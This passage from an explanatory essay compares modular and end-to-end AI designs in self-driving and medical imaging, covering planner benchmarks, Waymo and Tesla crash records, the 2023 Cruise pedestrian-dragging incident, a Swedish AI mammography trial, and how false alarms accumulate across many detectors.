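The DriveZero project also tested planners that received exact information about the road and other road users, much like a perfect object list. On NAVSIM, a well-known rule-based planner scored 89.1 with this information and a learned planner scored 95.8. DriveZero's camera network, trained to imitate the learned planner, scored 95.3, and human drivers scored 94.8. In these scenes, the classical design's weakness was apparently its hand-written planner, not its object list.

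That doesn't settle the argument about lost information, because no real detector produces a perfect list, and short recorded scenes probably contain few cases that depend on a pedestrian's glance or a traffic worker's gesture. Even so, Xiaomi's small test fleet uses a pipeline that combines the learned planner with separate modules for object detection and mapping.

Giving a planner more information can make it perform worse. In *What Matters for Scalable and Robust Learning in End-to-End Driving Planners?*, Holtz, Hanselmann and colleagues (2026) varied how much of a network's internal map of its surroundings reached the planner. With all 10,000 cells of the map, the car succeeded on 36% of Bench2Drive routes. When they cut off the sides and merged the remaining cells into 375, it succeeded on 57%. With 240 cells, success fell to 41%.

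Holtz and colleagues think the planner with the full map had learned to rely on irrelevant details, such as distant landmarks that coincided with certain actions in training. The planner's average distance from the expert's path was nearly the same with 10,000 cells as with 375, so an open-loop test would not have shown the improvement. On NAVSIM's real recordings, merging cells raised the score by only one point. A narrow interface can therefore help a planner learn, but engineers have to test to find the right width.

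End-to-end networks can also crash into road users they have detected. *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving* (2026) examined collisions in deliberately dangerous simulated scenes. Two networks, DiffusionDrive and SparseDrive, had each detected the other road user in about 96% of their collisions. DiffusionDrive detected threats from the side best, but still crashed in half of the runs with such threats. Better detection would have prevented few of the collisions. A separate checker might have prevented more, even if it relied on the network's own detections, because these usually included the other road user.

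### Waymo's and Tesla's road records

Waymo has the strongest published safety record of any driverless service. In an analysis reported by Fortune in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (November 2026), the company compared more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026 with the record of comparable human drivers. It found that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes over the same distance.

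The distance is still too short to compare deaths precisely. At the American death rate that Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would be involved in about three deaths over 270 million miles, so one death more or less would change the result considerably.

Injury figures also miss dangerous behaviour that hurts no one. On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo from freeways after several of its cars entered a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. Waymo said nobody was hurt and no car crashed. It then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide, for the second time that year, but kept driving on city streets. Several cars may have made this mistake because the same software gap can affect many cars in a fleet. Later that month, Carscoops reported in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that one of the two recalls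 did not yet have a fix.

Tesla's record is harder to interpret because most of its cars have a human supervisor. In October 2024, NHTSA began investigating about 2.4 million Teslas equipped with Full Self-Driving after four crashes in conditions such as sun glare, fog and dust. One of the crashes killed a pedestrian. In October 2025, NHTSA opened another investigation, covering about 2.9 million cars, after reports that the software had run red lights and driven into oncoming lanes. Opening an investigation does not mean NHTSA has found a defect.

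Tesla launched a robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025, at first with an employee in the passenger seat who could stop the car. Crash records from that period therefore don't measure the software alone. Tesla also had NHTSA withhold descriptions of its early robotaxi crashes, so outsiders couldn't judge who or what had caused them.

Nobody can credit the difference between the two companies' records to architecture, because too much else differs:

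- **Sensors:** Waymo combines cameras, lidar and radar, while Tesla relies on cameras.
- **Maps and operating domain:** Waymo drives in areas it has mapped in detail, while Tesla's customers use its supervised system on almost any road.
- **Human help:** Waymo's cars can ask remote staff for advice. A Tesla driver can correct a mistake before it becomes a crash, or fail to.
- **Reporting:** NHTSA requires reports of even minor crashes involving driverless systems, but only of more serious ones involving driver assistance.

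Operating domain alone can produce a large gap in crash rates. Suppose two systems drive equally well, each with two crashes per million miles downtown and 0.5 on freeways. If one does 90% of its driving downtown and the other does 90% on freeways, their overall rates are 1.85 and 0.65 crashes per million miles, which makes the first look almost three times as dangerous. Architecture may be one of the smaller differences between Waymo and Tesla, since both now train large networks to do most of the driving.

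### A fallback that caused harm

In a crash in San Francisco on 2 October 2023, a single wrong classification turned a safety measure into a hazard. A car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked but hit her and stopped with her underneath.

According to Exponent, an engineering firm that Cruise hired to investigate, the car's software then wrongly classified the collision as a side impact. The car therefore drove towards the side of the road, dragging the woman about 6 metres. Pulling over makes sense after a minor side impact because a car stopped in a traffic lane can cause another crash. If the software had recognised a frontal collision with a pedestrian, the car would have stayed where it was.

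As in Tempe, later steps treated an uncertain classification as certain. But the Cruise car had already reached a safer state by stopping, and its fallback made it move again. Cruise recalled the software in all 950 of its cars and changed how they respond after a collision. A more cautious rule would keep the car still after any impact unless it can rule out a person underneath. That rule would sometimes leave a car blocking traffic, but it wouldn't depend on classifying the impact correctly.

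A single network would not produce a collision label that could be wrong, but it could hardly have learned how to respond to a person under the car, because very few recordings of that situation exist.

### A narrow system in a randomised trial

Medicine can test a narrow system far more rigorously than anyone has tested a self-driving car. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers and colleagues, January 2026) reports the full results of a Swedish trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women either to the usual reading of their breast X-rays by two radiologists or to a reading supported by AI. The comparison between Waymo and Tesla lacks this random assignment, which makes groups similar in age, health and everything else that could affect the result.

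The software gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read most examinations, and two read those with the highest score. Both groups had similar numbers of false alarms. Interim results had shown a 44% cut in the radiologists' reading workload.

| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Cancers diagnosed before the next screening | 82 | 93 |
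| Share found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |

Screening with AI found 76 more cancers, but only 11 fewer cancers appeared before the next screening, and that difference could be due to chance. Some of the extra cancers might have stayed harmless or caused no symptoms until later. The trial shows that AI support finds more cancers with less work, but it does not yet show that AI support saves lives.

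The trial was possible because the software has one well-defined job, and because follow-up eventually reveals many of the cancers that screening missed. Cancer is also common enough to count, at about one case per 140 women, while a dangerous failure that happens once in 10 million hours of driving is too rare. But the trial compared radiologists plus a narrow model with radiologists alone, so it can't show whether a general model would have done better or worse.

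### Twenty detectors on one scan

A hospital that wants to look for more than breast cancer might install a separate detector for each disease. Even if every detector works well by itself, their false alarms add up. If each of k detectors correctly clears a share s of healthy patients, and their false alarms are independent, then

P(at least one false alarm) = 1 − sᵏ

This is Lusser's law again, applied to false alarms:

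| Number of detectors | Each clears 95% | Each clears 99% | Each clears 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 5 | 23% | 5% | 0.5% |
| 20 | 64% | 18% | 2% |
| 50 | 92% | 39% | 5% |

With 20 detectors that each clear 95% of healthy patients, 64% of healthy patients trigger at least one alarm. To keep that figure at 5%, each detector would have to clear about 99.74%.

Independence is a strong assumption, because a blurred scan or an old scar may set off several detectors at once, so the alarms fall on fewer patients. False alarms would affect only 5% of healthy patients if the 20 detectors always flagged the same people, and 100% if no two detectors ever flagged the same person. Both cases average one false alarm per healthy patient, so overlap reduces the number of people called back but not the total number of alarms.

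Most alarms would also be wrong. Suppose 20 detectors each check the scans of 1,000 patients for a different disease, each disease is present in five patients, and each detector catches 90% of cases. Together, the detectors raise 90 correct alarms. If each one clears 95% of the patients without its disease, they also raise 995 false alarms, so only about one alarm in 12 is correct. If each clears 99%, there are 199 false alarms and nearly one alarm in three is correct.

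Replacing the 20 detectors with one general model doesn't remove the problem, because the model still has to make 20 decisions. But it could help by considering the findings together. For instance, a model that recognises a scar from an old operation may not mistake it for a tumour, whereas a separate tumour detector may have no label for scars.

Companies already sell such tools. Aidoc, which makes radiology software, announced in January 2026 that the FDA had cleared a tool that uses one foundation model to flag 14 urgent conditions on abdominal CT scans. If such a tool wrongly flagged 2% of healthy patients for each condition, and the false alarms were independent, about a quarter of healthy patients would get at least one false alarm. The actual share depends on how much the false alarms overlap, which accuracy figures for each condition don't show.

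Evidence that one model can help with many findings is stronger than evidence that it reduces false alarms. In *Effect of a comprehensive deep-learning model on the accuracy of chest x-ray interpretation by radiologists*, Seah and colleagues (2021) tested a single network that covers 127 findings. With its help, 20 radiologists raised their average AUROC from 0.713 to 0.808, and their accuracy improved significantly on 102 of the findings. The study did not compare the network with 127 separate detectors.

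The general models in the study of bowel injuries raised more false alarms than the specialist models, but some of that gap probably came from the alarm thresholds, which a hospital can adjust. Before choosing between one general model and many detectors, a hospital could set both to catch the same share of real disease, run them on the same scans from healthy patients, and count how many patients trigger at least one alarm under each.
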